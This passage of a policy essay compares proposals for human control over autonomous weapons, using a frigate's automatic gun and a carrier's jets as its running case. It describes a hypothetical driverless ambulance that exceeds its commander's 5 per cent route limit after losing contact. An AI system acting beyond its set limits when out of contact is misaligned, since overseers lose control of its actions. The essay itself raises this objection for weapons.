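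Where people may be inside the target, some philosophers also object that respect for human dignity requires a person to decide whether another person dies. Better statistics can't answer this objection. It applies to the jet, even though the captain never intended to fire at anyone, but not to a missile.

### Rules that would bind the captain

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) propose that states agree on how much control each use of a weapon requires. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

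1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

The default would be Level 1 or 2 for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in orderly enough surroundings, then Level 4 would be sufficient. An ability to loiter, learn from data or act in a swarm would be a reason for more control. Under this strict default, a government could not field a new kind of autonomous weapon merely because nobody had thought to prohibit it.

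Amoroso and Tamburrini chose this design partly to make agreement easier. They say the use of Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and MANTIS against missiles and shells has gone unchallenged, and they think military powers might accept a general duty of human control if they could negotiate exceptions for these weapons. Level 5 would be incompatible with meaningful human control. Limits set in advance would be enough on their own only if they were so narrow in space and time that each targeting decision could reliably be traced to a human operator.

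The main objection to the scheme is that Level 4 relies on a human veto, and the fastest attacks leave too little time for one. The frigate's gun would formally qualify as Level 4, but a sailor has only 6 seconds to stop it firing at something that approaches at 800 metres per second, so in such an engagement it operates close to Level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision can become perfunctory at superhuman speed. They apply the warning to offensive weapons, but people think no faster when they supervise defensive ones.

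Trophy is at Level 5 whenever it fires, though it might still qualify because it reacts only to threats close to its own tank. But a crew may leave it on for hours, and Amoroso and Tamburrini don't say how short a period has to be. Permitting some defensive weapons at Level 5 and regulating their envelopes would be more honest than classifying them by an override that nobody can use.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a rule much easier to check. At least five seconds would have to pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack, and commanders could require more. The number comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. According to the proposal, drivers can't build even minimal situation awareness in under about three seconds, and extra time keeps helping until about seven, which puts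 five in the middle of the range.

The evidence for a limit at the upper end is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe. But those delays left people with out-of-date information, so the research is weak evidence that giving them longer to think about current information does harm. In its proposal, the group also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003, and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, a crew can have about twelve times the proposed minimum and still accept the computer's mistake.

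The main objection here is that the rule mostly doesn't apply to weapons that must fire within seconds. The proposal exempts active protection systems such as Trophy, guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and other defences against incoming munitions. Commanders could also obtain waivers. The exemption is sensible, because a five-second wait would make Trophy useless. But it covers defence against munitions, not aircraft, and in an automatic engagement the machine classifies the target. If the frigate's gun mistakes the jet for a missile, the pilot loses the five-second wait that was meant to catch that mistake.

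How much a delay weakens the defence also depends on when it starts. If the five seconds start at lock-on, a missile at 800 metres per second covers 4 km and is still 4 km away when they end, so the gun can open fire at its usual distance. If they start when the gun is ready to fire at 3.2 km, the missile hits the ship a second before the delay ends. For some ship guns, a rule requiring an early signal could give the sailor five seconds without weakening the defence.

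### Instructions that the captain gives

The scale and the five-second rule would limit what a captain may order. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) focuses more on how a commander can prepare an order well enough to be responsible for its results. She adapts the advance care directive from medicine, in which patients state the treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. Her advance control directive would set out what an autonomous weapon may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow.

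The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, and experts in simulation and decision-making. In simulation, they would slow a fast engagement until people could examine each decision, change the settings and run it again. They would speed up slow operations, such as a long underwater patrol, so that nobody had to watch hours of inactivity. The commander would then sign the directive.

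Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain:

1. a general description of the weapon, including its sensors and weaknesses
2. the conditions it can work in, such as terrain and weather
3. the missions it may carry out, and their limits
4. the legal and other rules that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for what, including the manufacturer
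7. safety procedures
8. what to do with a damaged machine
9. what the machine must record for later review.

A directive for the frigate would therefore contain much more than a sector, a height and a speed. If the team simulated a jet with a broken transponder, it would probably discover the need for a corridor before anyone was in danger. Devitt also insists that the commander receive all the relevant facts. In her view, a commander who signs after seeing only some of them is not truly making the decision and can't be fully responsible for it.

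The strongest evidence against Devitt's proposal comes from the medical practice it imitates, as she acknowledges. Advance care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are deep enough to prepare for what happens. She answers that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and won't depart from the agreement. That makes the gun more predictable, but if the situation has changed since the commander signed, the gun endangers the jet by sticking to the plan.

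The analogy also fails because patients bear the risk of their own directives, whereas a captain's directive may kill a pilot who never agreed to it. The captain's directive therefore needs an independent check, for example by someone from the carrier's air wing.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase differently. They start from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent and act on it within limits that engineers had tested and certified. Devitt wants commanders to work out the permitted actions beforehand, while Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to use initiative when the plan no longer fits. They argue that direct control loses the speed of automation and requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam.

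Their only detailed example is a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway, which the commander approves afterwards.

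That is probably the right decision for an ambulance. The main objection to using the same approach for a gun is that its limits would loosen when it lost contact, just when nobody could supervise it. A gun that could exceed its 50-metre ceiling by 7 per cent would fire at a jet at 53 metres. It might also save the ship from a missile that climbed to 53 metres before diving, but only the captain should decide to take that risk.

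The example is also of little help with decisions that take seconds, because the vehicle has time to compare three routes and discuss them with the commander. Hepworth and colleagues say that a robot with few actions and narrow limits offers a commander little, and a last-ditch gun is close to that description. One of their ideas would still help on a ship. The vehicle repeats its orders and limits to the commander before it leaves, and a gun's console could likewise display the sector, height, speed and finishing time and require an officer to confirm them before the gun entered automatic mode.

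| Proposal | When people use their judgement | Effect on the frigate's gun | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale | When states agree on exceptions, and during supervision | Allowed at Level 4 | The veto may be too short to use |
| Devitt's advance control directive | In simulation, before deployment | Allowed under a signed directive | Plans miss what nobody foresaw |
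| Hepworth and colleagues' human command | When the commander states the intent and limits | Unclear; suited to machines with more discretion | The machine may exceed its limits |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's five seconds | Between the recommendation and the shot | Exempt against missiles | Leaves out the fastest weapons |

A navy could use Devitt's method to write the envelope for an exception under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, so it need not choose between them. The five-second rule would suit the slower engagements left to the crew, such as the one with the drone. Mission command is harder to combine with the other proposals because the machine would have to interpret its limits instead of simply obeying them.

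### What makes prior control real

How much control a signed order or a well-chosen envelope provides depends on how well the gun has been tested. Engineers usually want to know whether a gun hits missiles, but for prior control it matters just as much whether it holds fire when it should. To test this, the navy would have to unload the gun and fly friendly jets past the frigate with their transponders off, in the sea conditions and radio interference that the ship is likely to meet. It would need about 300 passes without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the gun wrongly selects as targets fewer than 1 in 100 jets outside its envelope.

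Few navies could afford that many flights, so most of the passes would have to be simulations. Devitt describes a wargame tool that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages to show how this harms decisions. It can reveal weaknesses that a test without these faults would miss, but it includes only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of. The crew also needs a quick test on the day. Gettysburg's sailors didn't know that their IFF had stopped working, and tests from a year earlier could not have detected the failure.

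Crews need training in setting limits as well as in running the console. Devitt would train commanders to reason about probabilities and work through hypothetical cases. On the frigate, an exercise could give officers a flight schedule, an intelligence report and half an hour to write an envelope, then simulate an attack in which one jet returns early. This would test their skill in setting limits, which isn't tested by rote drills like those that left Patriot crews unprepared.

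Sailors must be able to override the gun within the veto window. The navy can test this in realistic trials where sailors do not know in advance which track will be friendly. If most of them take 8 seconds to stop the gun and the window is 6, the navy should treat the engagement as out of the loop and set narrower limits, instead of relying on a sailor to stop it. A mistaken veto would be less dangerous if the override protected one track and left the gun free to fire at others.

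People may hesitate to use even a good override. Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute piece, expect this reluctance to grow as machines become more accurate, because operators will doubt their own judgement. They want armed forces to encourage intervention, but also to punish people whose unjustified intervention makes things worse. With six seconds to act, a sailor who fears punishment may do nothing. Jensen and Sharp would not punish an override that the circumstances justified, whatever its result. Sailors are more likely to trust that they won't be punished if the navy decides in advance which reasons are good enough, such as a radio call that a jet is returning.

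After each engagement, someone has to compare what the gun did with what the captain intended. Work's proposal would require an investigation whenever a weapon mistakenly attacks noncombatants. That requirement is too narrow for air defence, where the victims are often friendly aircrew, and it leaves out near misses. Successful shots need review too. The gun may have hit a missile even though its radar misjudged the missile's height by 30 metres, and the next object it misjudges in the same way could be a jet. Regular reviews would also provide the missing record of how often automatic fire is right.

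Finally, the captain has to end automatic mode when the airspace changes. Work notes that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The order for the frigate's gun should therefore list the events that end automatic mode early, such as a jet returning ahead of schedule, a failure of IFF or the data link, or an airliner in trouble. One officer should have the job of watching for them.

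If the data link failed, an alarm that required an immediate decision from the captain would be safer than having the gun return to manual control by itself, provided the captain still had time to decide. If the return to manual were automatic, an enemy could switch off the ship's automatic defence by jamming the link.

The hardest case is an attack while jets are landing. If the jets have enough fuel, the carrier can send them to wait outside the sector until the attack is over. If they don't, the captain must either leave the gun in automatic and risk hitting a jet, or have the crew fire by hand and risk being too slow to stop a missile. If the missile travels at 800 metres per second, the captain has to choose before it comes over the horizon.
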